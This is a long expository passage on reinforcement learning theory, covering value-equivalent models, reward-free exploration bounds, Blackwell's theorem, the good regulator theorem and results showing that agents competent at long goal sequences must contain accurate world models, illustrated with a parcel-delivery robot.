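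In the parcel example, with γ = 0.9 and one update, ε = 0.45 allows a model's expected value of v = (10, 0, 5) to lie anywhere between 5.5 and 6.5, so the admissible models form a band instead of a line. If the model must also be right about (0, 0, 10) to the same tolerance, the neighbour's probability must lie between 0.15 and 0.25 and the probability of delivery between 0.425 and 0.575. Only the true model met the exact versions of these two requirements, but a small region of models around it meets the approximate ones. Adding more functions with values between 0 and 10 can't reduce this region to the true model alone, because every model within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the truth is accurate enough on all of them.

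A tolerance also helps an agent that can't represent the truth. No setting of the robot's one-parameter model meets both requirements exactly, but setting the delivery probability to 0.52 meets both for any tolerance ε of at least 0.36.

### The price of a short list

Suppose Π contains every policy but V is a short list of functions. To plan well, the model needs roughly correct updates for the value functions of all policies, and most of these aren't on the list. Let β be the largest distance from any value function to the nearest function on the list. Swapping a value function for its nearest neighbour changes the result of k updates by at most γᵏβ in the environment, and by at most γᵏβ in the model. The model's error on the value function is therefore at most ε + 2γᵏβ. Repeating the updates until they converge divides this by 1 − γᵏ, and planning can lose twice the resulting error in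 values, so

loss ≤ 2(ε + 2γᵏβ) / (1 − γᵏ).

In the full theorem, the list also includes weighted sums of the listed functions, provided the weights sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to at most c. This multiplies ε by c but can make β much smaller, and the bound uses whichever c gives the lowest value. For example, with γ = 0.9, k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 20 to 9.6 if β is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.1 at c = 3. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so even the lower bound is almost uninformative.

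A higher order makes the choice of functions matter less. With k = 20 and c = 1, the bound in this example is about 0.5. But the model's error must then be at most 0.1 after 20 updates, and errors of 0.1 per update can add up to almost 0.9 by that point.

The same argument applies to value functions that the agent has estimated. If each estimate is wrong by at most e, e takes the place of β. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20ε + 36e for k = 1 and at most about 2.3ε + 0.55e for k = 20.

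These bounds account for a short list of functions but not a short list of policies. An agent whose model is wrong about a single policy can miss the only reward, as the ten-stage lock showed.

When capacity is limited, a longer list of functions can make planning worse. Grimm and colleagues fitted models of Four Rooms to between 1 and 19 random functions, capping the rank of the transition matrices at values from 1 to 101. In some settings with low caps, models fitted to fewer functions produced better policies. A longer list reduces β, but a small model can satisfy it only with a larger ε. The 2020 experiments had compared value equivalence with maximum likelihood and did not test for this trade-off. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small environment with ten runs per setting.

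### How many bits a model needs

Rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, deals with the fewest bits needed to describe something to a given accuracy. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) apply it to an agent that starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in. The information in a simplified model is the amount that seeing the model would narrow those beliefs. The model's distortion is the largest squared error in any Bellman update, over all states, policies in Π and functions in V. The rate R(D) is the fewest bits a model can carry while keeping the expected distortion at or below D. A tolerance of ε corresponds roughly to D = ε², except that D limits the average distortion over the agent's beliefs.

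Suppose an attempted delivery always ends the same way, but the robot doesn't know which way. The parcel might go to the customer (worth 10), the depot (0), the neighbour (5) or a locker (5), and the robot considers all four equally likely. Identifying the environment takes 2 bits. Knowing the attempt's exact value takes only 1.5 bits, because the neighbour and the locker are worth the same. If a second task rewards only the locker, the robot needs all 2 bits to know the attempt's value for both tasks.

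A model can carry fewer bits if some error is acceptable. A model that shows only whether the customer gets the parcel carries 0.81 bits and has an average squared error of about 4.2. With no information, the best a model can do is predict a value of 5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 12.5.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that R(D) can't fall when we add policies or functions. The distortion is a maximum over all required pairs of policy and function, so adding pairs can't lower it. Every model that meets the longer list of requirements within D therefore meets the shorter one too, so the shorter list never needs more bits. The number of bits can stay the same, as it does at D = 0 if the new function is redundant, such as 2v + 1 when v is already required.

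More bits also mean more data. Suppose the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. If Π includes every deterministic policy and V every value function, its expected shortfall per episode is at most

√(Γ R(D) / K) + 2H√D,

where Γ limits the squared shortfall per bit of information gained. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified model. To keep it constant when R doubles, the agent needs twice as many episodes. The second term is the cost of the simplification, and no amount of data removes it. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a suitable Γ exists, and they leave a practical version of their algorithm to future work.

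For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, the size of a full model, about S²A numbers, bounds the rate. If the model only has to reproduce the optimal Q-values for one reward, SAH numbers are enough, one for each state, action and step. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 4,000 numbers instead of 40,000.

An agent with a fixed memory has the reverse problem, since it must choose the model with the least distortion that fits. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with many small environments that run in parallel, where the nth gives rewards of at most 1/n. They suggest that an agent can learn the first few and ignore the rest. But with 1,000 environments, the first ten can supply only 2.9 of a possible 7.5 in reward per step, because rewards that shrink this slowly still add up. If the limit were 1/n², the first ten could supply 94% of the total, and the agent would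 lose little reward by ignoring the rest.

### Data for one reward, for many and for all

Two papers from 2020 measure the data that extra tasks require by the number of episodes an agent needs for exploration. In both, the agent explores without seeing any rewards and must then find policies whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) requires this for N reward functions, which the agent learns about only through samples attached to its recorded transitions. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) requires it for every possible reward function, but the agent receives the functions themselves after exploring.

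The table shows the rates and the older single-reward rate that both papers quote. The last column evaluates the lower bounds at 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, N = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the highest possible total reward. The formulas leave out constants and some logarithms, so only the ratios between rows mean much.

| Demand | Lower bound | Upper bound (main term) | Episodes in the example |
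|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | SAH²/ε² | SAH²/ε² | 1 million |
| N rewards | log(N) SAH²/ε² | log(N) SAH⁵/ε² | 6.9 million |
| Every reward | S²AH²/ε² | S²AH⁵/ε² | 100 million |

If one task takes a million episodes to learn, learning a thousand tasks separately would take a billion. Exploring once for all of them takes only about seven times as many episodes as a single task, because the same transitions are useful for every reward. The chance that the data are misleading about any particular reward falls exponentially as the data grow, so collecting about log N times as much data is enough to protect against being misled about any of N rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that the factor log N is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent also has to estimate the N reward functions from samples. Their proof doesn't apply if the agent is given the reward functions.

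### Where the extra factor of S comes from

To plan for one reward, the agent needs only one number for each state and action: the expected value of the next state. This average is easy to estimate no matter how many next states are possible. To plan for every reward, the agent's estimate must be accurate even for the function of the next state where its error is largest, and that depends on the whole distribution over next states.

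Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01, and the agent has recorded 10,000 transitions. Its estimate of each probability is typically off by about 0.0008. If a function is chosen in advance to be 1 in half the states and 0 in the others, the agent's estimate of its expected value is typically off by about 0.004. If the function is instead chosen after seeing the estimates, to be 1 exactly where the agent's probabilities are too high, the error is about 0.04, ten times as large. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the agent needs 100 times as much data to bring the error back to 0.004, a factor equal to the number of states.

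This also explains why exploring for 100 rewards can take so much less data than exploring for all of them, even though exact Q-values for 100 suitable rewards would determine the dynamics of a 100-state environment. An agent that explores for one reward per state can have only a small error on each, but these errors can add up on a new reward that combines them. Jin and colleagues use exponentially many rewards in their lower bound for this reason. The factor log N doesn't reach 100 until N is about 10⁴³.

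Jin and colleagues' proof starts with a single state from which each action leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. To plan well for all rewards on the final states, the agent must learn these probabilities accurately, which takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes. The proof then places about S such states at the end of a branching path. A reward for visiting one of them forces the agent to go there and choose well, so it has to learn the probabilities for each one separately. The bound therefore has two factors of S, one for the states an action can start from and one for the states it can lead to.

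Even an agent that must plan for every reward doesn't need an accurate model of all the dynamics. If no policy is likely to reach a state, errors about what happens there hardly affect any total reward. Jin and colleagues' algorithm can ignore states that no policy reaches with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²), which is 1 in 100,000 in the example.

If we judge a model by its error on each transition separately, as Richens and colleagues do in their definition of a world model, the extra factor of S disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough to estimate every transition probability out of a state to within ε/δ, where δ is the highest probability of reaching that state under any policy.

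### Later improvements

Later work has closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SAH³/ε² as the settled rate for one reward. The power of H is higher than in the table because the dynamics here can change from step to step, so the agent has to learn H sets of transition probabilities. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) achieves the same main term for N rewards, up to logarithms, and S²AH³/ε² for every reward. It also proves a matching lower bound for the every-reward case, so the extra factor of S cannot be removed.

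The lower-order terms in these bounds can be larger than the main ones. In the example, the second term in Jin and colleagues' upper bound, S⁴AH⁷/ε, comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, while the main term comes to 10¹¹. The second term stays larger until ε falls below one in a million.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several earlier bounds. One covers every possible reward, has no second term, and comes to about 1 billion episodes in the example. Another, by Ridel and Cohen, covers N rewards and has a second term of about S²AH⁴ log(N)/ε, which brings its total to about 14 billion episodes. Between these two bounds, an agent with a thousand tasks would get the better guarantee by exploring for every possible reward, unless it needed ε below about 0.013.

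## What good one-shot choices reveal about an agent's knowledge

The results on value equivalence and Q-values assume that we can inspect the values an agent computes. Often we can see only its choices. A good choice constrains the model less than a correct value does, because it gives an inequality rather than an equation. If the courier robot is right to attempt the delivery when waiting until tomorrow is worth 4, the expected value of an attempt could be anything from 4 to 10.

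Further choices narrow this range. Suppose the robot is also right to attempt the delivery when waiting is worth 5.5, and right to wait when waiting is worth 6.5. The expected value of attempting the delivery must then lie between 5.5 and 6.5. We would learn the same from an estimate of 6 known to be accurate to within 0.5.

### Ten bets on one event

Suppose the customer is at home with probability 0.37, and an agent can try to win a prize either by betting that the customer is at home or by taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, λ. A good agent bets on the customer when λ is below 0.37 and takes the ticket when λ is above it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses evenly spaced lotteries. For ten choices, the chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The agent bets on the customer in the first four and takes the ticket in the other six. An observer who knows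 that the agent chooses well, but doesn't know the probability that the customer is at home, can infer that it is between 0.35 and 0.45.

With K evenly spaced bets, the interval is at most 1/K wide. An observer who picked each lottery after seeing the previous choice could halve the interval every time, so ten bets would narrow it to 1/1,024. The observer would need fewer questions, but the agent's task would be no easier, because it would have to be ready for any of 1,023 lotteries. Evenly spaced bets also reveal little about rare events. With these ten lotteries, a good agent makes the same choices for an event with probability 0.04 as for one that never happens.

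The method needs bets at a range of known odds. If every bet is at even odds, the agent makes the same choices whether the customer is home 60% or 90% of the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives an example in which this is true even for bets on every possible sequence of future observations.

Richens and colleagues prove a related result for agents whose goal is always to reach one of a given set of states at the next step. Such an agent only has to compare its actions with each other. Any choices it makes would be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, and in such an environment any given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1. So even perfect choices for all these goals don't limit the probability of any single transition. A lottery avoids this problem because we already know its chance of success. Richens and colleagues avoid it by using goals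 that take many steps.

All these inferences assume that the agent chooses well. If we know only that its choices fit its own beliefs, the same ten bets measure those beliefs, which may be false.

### What small mistakes hide

A wrong choice near the threshold costs very little. The table shows the cost when the true probability is 0.37.

| Lottery's chance | Right choice | Loss in chance of winning if wrong | Loss as a share of the best chance |
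|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Customer | 0.12 | 32% |
| 0.35 | Customer | 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.45 | Lottery | 0.08 | 18% |
| 0.55 | Lottery | 0.18 | 33% |

With a failure rate δ of 0.1, the agent's chance of winning each bet may be up to 10% lower than the best possible chance. The agent can then choose either option at 0.35 but must choose correctly everywhere else.

An observer who knows δ has to widen the interval at both ends. A bet on the customer at 0.35 now shows only that the probability is at least 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. Taking the ticket at 0.45 shows only that it is at most 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the width of the interval grows from 0.1 to 0.185. More bets would narrow the interval, but even if the agent faced every possible lottery and switched exactly at 0.37, the probability could still be anywhere from 0.333 to 0.411. *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses the same kind of bet to study agents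 that are good only on average.

### Blackwell's theorem

Each of these bets tests one probability. To find out what an agent must know to choose well in many problems, we can ask which sources of information would be good enough for all of them. The statistician David Blackwell developed the standard way of comparing sources.

A source gives a signal whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. A decision problem is a set of options with a payoff for each option in each state. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source more informative than another if its user can do at least as well as the other's user in every decision problem.

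Suppose one doorbell camera is right about whether the customer is at home 90% of the time, and another is right 80% of the time. If we flip one in eight of the first camera's reports at random, they are right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. The second camera is therefore equivalent to the first with added noise. Nobody can do better with the second camera than with the first, because anyone who has the first can add the noise and then follow whatever rule they would have used with the second.

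The converse is also true, by Blackwell's theorem. Source A is at least as good as source B for every decision problem exactly when we can produce B's signals by adding noise to A's. The noise can depend on A's signal but not on the state itself, and merging two signals into one counts as noise. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for cases with two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the result for sources with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction.

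To see why the converse holds, suppose that no noise turns A's signals into B's. Give the decision maker one option for each of B's signals. If she sees B's signal and always takes the matching option, she produces a joint distribution of options and states that no rule based on A can reproduce. The joint distributions she can reach with A form a convex set, and this one lies outside it, so some table of payoffs gives her a higher expected payoff with B than any rule based on A. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) uses these joint distributions to show that only the payoffs need to vary, while the options and the prior probabilities of the states can stay fixed.

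### When a poorer source is good enough

A less informative source can be just as good if the list of problems is short. Suppose a parcel reached the customer with probability 0.5, returned to the depot with probability 0.3 and went to the neighbour with probability 0.2. A full tracking report shows where the parcel is, while a short report shows only whether the customer has it. A dispatcher may have to decide whether to refund the customer, which is right only if the parcel didn't arrive. She may also have to decide whether and where to send a van to collect the parcel. A right decision earns 10 and a wrong one earns 0.

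| Expected payoff | Full report | Short report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Collection | 10 | 8 | 5 |

If she only has to decide on refunds, the short report is as good as the full one. It is worse for collection because, when the customer doesn't have the parcel, her best guess is the depot, which is right only 60% of the time. Adding noise to the short report can't turn it into the full one, because the short report is the same whether the parcel is at the depot or with the neighbour.

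Blackwell's 1953 paper also compares sources using only problems with a fixed number of options. When the world has just two possible states, comparing sources on two-option problems, such as bets, gives the same ranking as comparing them on all problems.

Blackwell also showed that we can replace a signal with its posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state given the signal, and the user can still do just as well in every decision problem. This doesn't show that an agent has to keep the posterior, since a dispatcher who handles only refunds can manage with less.

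### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved an influential theorem about control that seemed to show that success always requires a model. They studied a regulator that acts on a system to keep an outcome steady, and measured its success by the outcome's entropy, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. If its actions in one state led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the outcome that was already more common. If several actions led to the same outcome, it would need only one of them.

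Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's state. This definition is very easy to meet. John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies the state would qualify, and Richens and colleagues object that one that does the same thing in every state would too. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it.

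Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city where the streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing gets a perfectly predictable outcome, so by this measure it does better than one that fights the garbage and sometimes fails. Wentworth replied that we can turn expected utility maximisation into entropy minimisation by defining a suitable outcome, but accepted that the original proof doesn't cover this construction.

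Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a different replacement for the theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it in model-like terms. This doesn't by itself show that the agent stores anything we could use to predict its environment.

### Wentworth's repair

In Wentworth's version, the agent first receives some data and stores a summary. It then loses access to the data, learns which problem it faces, and chooses using only the summary and the problem. The dispatcher is in this position if she reads the tracking data in the morning, keeps a note, and finds out in the afternoon what she has to decide.

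Besides this order of events, the theorem has three main conditions. The agent must choose optimally, its summary must contain as little information as possible, and the problems must be varied enough that any two different posteriors the data can produce have different best choices in at least one problem. Under these conditions, two sets of data lead to the same summary if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

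The proof compares two sets of data. If they give the same posterior, the same choices are best in every problem, so separate summaries would hold more information than the agent needs. If the posteriors differ, the best choices differ in some problem, and the agent can make them only if the summaries differ. Wentworth assumes a single optimal strategy for simplicity, and argues that the result holds without this assumption.

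Suppose the morning's data can put the chance that the customer has the parcel at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. If the dispatcher only has to choose between betting that the customer has it and entering a lottery with a 0.35 chance of winning, her note only has to distinguish 0.2 from the other two values. If she may also be offered a lottery with a 0.7 chance, the note has to distinguish all three. These two choices are therefore varied enough for the theorem, and her note could simply be A, B or C, with one letter for each value.

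A summary can separate all the posteriors without revealing what they are, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. Data that put the chance at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8 would lead to the same three notes and the same choices. To work out the probabilities from her behaviour, we would need to offer her bets at many different odds and see how she uses the note. Another commenter on the post argued similarly that the summary encodes the posterior only together with the agent's strategy.

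### How much depends on the assumptions

If small mistakes are acceptable, the agent can merge posteriors that are close together. Suppose the dispatcher writes down 0.38 when the chance is really 0.37 or 0.39. She chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance of winning lies between the true chance and 0.38, and the mistake lowers her chance of winning by at most 0.01.

The order of events matters more. If she knows in the morning that she will have to decide about a refund, she can write down the decision and forget everything else. If she still has the data in the afternoon, she doesn't need a note. A lookup table that lists the best choice for every combination of data and problem would work just as well, and it wouldn't have to contain a posterior. Wentworth's theorem applies to what an agent must remember, so it doesn't cover every agent that chooses well.

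The requirement to store as little as possible is less important. Without it, the dispatcher could keep a complete copy of the tracking data. We could still work out the posterior from that copy, so she would still have at least that much information, but we could no longer conclude that she keeps nothing else.

The variety of problems is the hardest condition to meet, because a fact can affect the agent's payoff without affecting its choice. If the chance of delivery rises from 0.8 to 0.9, an even-odds bet on delivery becomes more valuable, but it was already the right bet, so the note doesn't need to include the change. Wentworth pointed this out to a reader who had summarised the condition as requiring only that every aspect of the system be relevant.

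One commenter applied the theorem to neural networks and doubted that training data would ever be varied enough in the strict sense. They suggested that a network instead stores whatever information has mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth agreed with the outline, but warned that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to those in the theorem.

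Even when all the conditions hold, the posterior is only as accurate as the data allow. The unknown "state" can be the dynamics of an environment, with the agent's past experience as the data. Varied problems then force the agent to keep everything its experience reveals about the dynamics, but a short or unlucky experience may reveal little or be misleading. The ten bets set a higher standard because they compare the agent's choices with the best ones given the true probability. An agent can reliably meet that standard only if its information is good enough to bring its estimate close to the true probability.

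## Why competence at long sequences of goals requires an accurate model

We can infer a probability from an agent's choice between a bet and a lottery only if we know the lottery's odds, and most environments contain no such lottery. Richens and colleagues show that we don't need a lottery if the agent is good at long sequences of goals. A goal that repeats one transition many times makes the agent bet on how often that transition will occur, and the agent's first action shows which way it bets. We can estimate every transition probability in the environment from enough of these choices, and the estimates improve as the goals get longer.

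The theorem implies that if an agent is good enough at long sequences of goals, its policy contains an accurate model of the world, even if the agent was trained without an explicit one. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent can do without an internal model because the world is its own best model. Agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks, which seems to support Brooks, but they may have learned a model implicitly.

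### The environment and the agent

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. There are no rewards.

The parcel example doesn't fit these assumptions if nothing more happens after a delivery. Suppose instead that the robot can always go back to the depot, collect a new parcel and return to the customer's door. Each attempt has the same odds as before, including a 0.3 chance that the parcel goes back to the depot, but the robot can now repeat it any number of times, as the proof requires. The theorem doesn't cover environments where an accident can destroy the robot.

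As before, the agent must achieve at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success on every goal of depth up to n. Its policy must also be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained. They also don't assume that its preferences are consistent, which is an assumption of many older theorems about rational choice.

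### How the goals work

Each sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent has to complete its sub-goals in order. A goal can also offer several alternative sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

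For the courier robot, a sequence might require it to attempt a delivery at some point and the customer to have the parcel at the next step. Only the first attempt counts, so if the parcel goes back to the depot, the robot has failed the whole sequence. Without this rule, the robot could repeat the attempt until it worked, so a delivery with a 1% chance of success would be as good as one with a 99% chance.

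### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose we want to know how often a delivery attempt ends with the parcel back at the depot. We can give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can sound its horn and then make ten attempts, with at most k ending with the parcel back at the depot, or it can flash its lights and then make ten attempts, with more than k ending that way. The horn and the lights only mark which alternative the robot has chosen, so any two different actions would work.

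The robot can't influence the odds. Whichever alternative it chooses, it has to make all ten attempts, and it can always get back to the door for the next one. Its best chance of success is therefore the binomial probability of getting the right number of returns in ten independent attempts.

| k | Chance of at most k returns | Chance of more than k returns | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
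| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Lights |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lights |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Lights |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Horn |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn |

A perfect agent switches from lights to horn at k = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. An observer who sees only the switch can infer that the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, because the agent would otherwise switch at a different k.

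This works without a lottery because the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1. If the agent chooses one, it is treating that one as having a chance of at least ½. The agent has to choose before its first attempt, so it can't learn the odds along the way.

A deterministic agent has to choose one option. If it could choose at random instead, a coin flip would always give it exactly a ½ chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that an agent could therefore meet the standard for δ = 0.5 on these goals while revealing nothing about the environment.

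### From the switch to an error bound

An imperfect agent may choose the less likely alternative, as long as that alternative's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. At k = 2 in the table, the ratio of the two chances is 0.62. An agent with δ = 0.4 could therefore switch one step early, which would give an estimate of 0.2. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to choose correctly at every k.

In general, let P be the probability we want to measure, N the number of attempts, and X the number of times the transition occurs. Let k* be the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k". Its choices at k* and k* − 1 imply that

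Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and Pr(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

If δ is 0, both right-hand sides are ½, so k* is a median of X. With a larger δ, k* can move away from the middle of the distribution, but not far into either tail. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, and its one-sided form gives

|k* − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for making the attempt and one for its outcome, and the first action uses one more. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N gives the bound in the theorem, for the estimate P̂ = k*/N:

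|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives the bound for n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, and δ = 0.1.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% |

Depth affects the bound more than reliability does. Quadrupling the depth roughly halves the bound, while reducing δ from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 5%. For P = 0.5, the bound is 0.071 for an agent with δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001, slightly lower than the 0.075 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101.

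Even such an unreliable agent must have an accurate model, because in a long goal one alternative is usually far more likely than the other. With P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, for example, the chance of at most 15 occurrences is 0.3%. An agent that chose this alternative would have much less than a tenth of the best possible chance of success, so it would fail the standard even at δ = 0.9.

The bound is also quite loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution. With P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the exact binomial probabilities force the agent to switch at 25, so the estimate has no error. An observer who sees this switch and knows δ can infer that P is between about 0.485 and 0.515. Richens and colleagues also derive a better approximation for small δ and large n, in which one part of the error shrinks like δ/√n and the rest like 1/n.

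*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the bound with measured errors in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a depth of 100, the bound allowed an error of about 0.053. Their own bound, for a different set of goals, allowed about 0.007 and stayed close to the measured error. But they measured errors only for transitions that had passed a check against the true probabilities, and this check tends to select ones with small errors.

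### Why rare transitions may stay unlearned

For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is larger than the probability itself, because a perfect agent chooses as it would if the transition were impossible. The chance that the transition never occurs in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the agent chooses "at most 0". It makes the same choice for any probability below about 0.014.

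A perfect agent treats a transition probability of 0.01 differently from 0 only if it has at least 69 attempts, which means a depth of 139. Measuring the probability accurately takes far longer goals. With δ = 0.1, the theorem requires a depth of about 22,000 to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or reliability need only a sparse model, which covers the more common transitions.

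This conclusion is too weak for some environments, because the proof uses only goals that repeat a single transition. The agent has to be good at all goals up to depth n, including those that compare different outcomes. Suppose one attempt in 100 damages the parcel, and half of all attempts still end in delivery. We could let the robot choose between damaging the parcel on its next attempt, which has a chance of 0.01, and making a delivery on each of its next seven attempts, which has a chance of 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. A good agent chooses damage, but it switches to deliveries if only six are required, because their chance is then about 0.016.

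An observer who knows the probability of delivery, and that δ is 0.1, can infer from these two choices that the probability of damage is between about 0.007 and 0.017. The goals have a depth of at most 15, so an agent that is good at all goals of that depth must account for a 1% risk, provided the environment has another outcome of moderate probability to compare it with. If everything else in the environment is certain, this comparison isn't possible. At any depth, the agent can ignore transitions that are rare enough, but the probability below which it can ignore them can be much lower than the bound suggests.

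### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is the earlier result about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next step. Even perfect choices for these goals don't determine any of the transition probabilities, because the actions might all have the same effect. The result also holds when the actions' effects differ. For example, the robot might be able to either attempt a delivery or ring the neighbour's bell. We can compare the true environment with an altered one, in which the parcel goes back to the depot 99% of the time whatever the robot does, and the true probabilities apply only the other 1% of the time.

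| | Delivered | Depot | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, true | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neighbour's bell, true | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Attempt, altered | 0.005 | 0.993 | 0.002 |
| Neighbour's bell, altered | 0.001 | 0.992 | 0.007 |

Each difference between the two actions is a hundredth of its true size but has the same sign, so the best action is the same in both environments for every possible set of outcomes. A perfect myopic agent could behave identically in both, even though an attempt sends the parcel back to the depot with probability 0.3 in one and 0.993 in the other.

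We can still learn how the actions compare. If the robot attempts the delivery when its goal is for the customer to have the parcel, attempting must be at least as likely to achieve that goal as ringing the neighbour's bell. If it chooses the same action whether its goal is to reach a set of outcomes or to avoid it, both actions must be equally likely to produce an outcome in that set. These comparisons rule out many models. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy, but this is true only of each probability on its own.

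Such a comparison would measure the odds of one option if we knew the odds of the other, as we do with a lottery. For example, if we knew that ringing the neighbour's bell leads to delivery 10% of the time, the robot's choice would show that an attempt does so at least 10% of the time. In the longer either-or goals, the fixed total of 1 makes measurement possible in the same way. An either-or goal with only one attempt shows only whether P is above or below ½. *What Capable Agents Must Know* likewise concludes that being good at single-attempt goals doesn't require an accurate model.

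### A small set of goals is enough

The theorem assumes the agent is good at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a tiny fraction of them. For each transition, it needs one goal for each value of k that offers a real choice, so 50 attempts require 50 goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, so the proof needs 100,000 goals in all. *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives the general count as proportional to n|A||S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. As with the lotteries, an observer who halves the range each time needs only about six questions per transition, but the agent still has to be ready for every goal.

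These goals are simple to describe but contain a huge number of alternatives. A goal about 50 attempts must allow for every order in which the transition might occur or fail, which gives 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough. In one, the transition occurs r times in a row, and in the other it fails to occur s times in a row.

For instance, the robot might choose between two options, one that succeeds if its next attempt sends the parcel back to the depot and one that succeeds if its next s attempts all end some other way. The first has a 0.3 chance of success, and the second has a chance of 0.7³ = 0.343 for s = 3 and 0.7⁴ = 0.240 for s = 4. A perfect agent therefore picks the second option when s = 3 and the first when s = 4. An observer who sees only this switch can infer that the true probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. This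 range is narrower than the one from the ten-attempt goals, even though these goals have at most 9 sub-goals instead of 21. Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents with δ below ½, the error of this method shrinks like (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

The disadvantage is that success becomes extremely unlikely as the sequences get longer. The chance of 50 attempts in a row without a return to the depot is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. The failure rate is still well defined, because it compares the agent's chance of success with the best possible chance, but nobody could measure it by letting the agent try. The goals that count occurrences don't have this problem, because one alternative always has a chance of at least ½.

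Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for any task in the same environment. They say this might explain how large AI models acquire abilities they weren't specifically trained for. The theorem shows only that the agent would have the necessary information. To use it on a new task, the agent would also need to be able to plan.

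### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of randomly chosen actions. Each agent learned a model from its experience and used it to choose between a run of occurrences and a run of non-occurrences, as in Cifuentes's goals. The method extracted probabilities from these choices alone. The table shows the average error of those probabilities.

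| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
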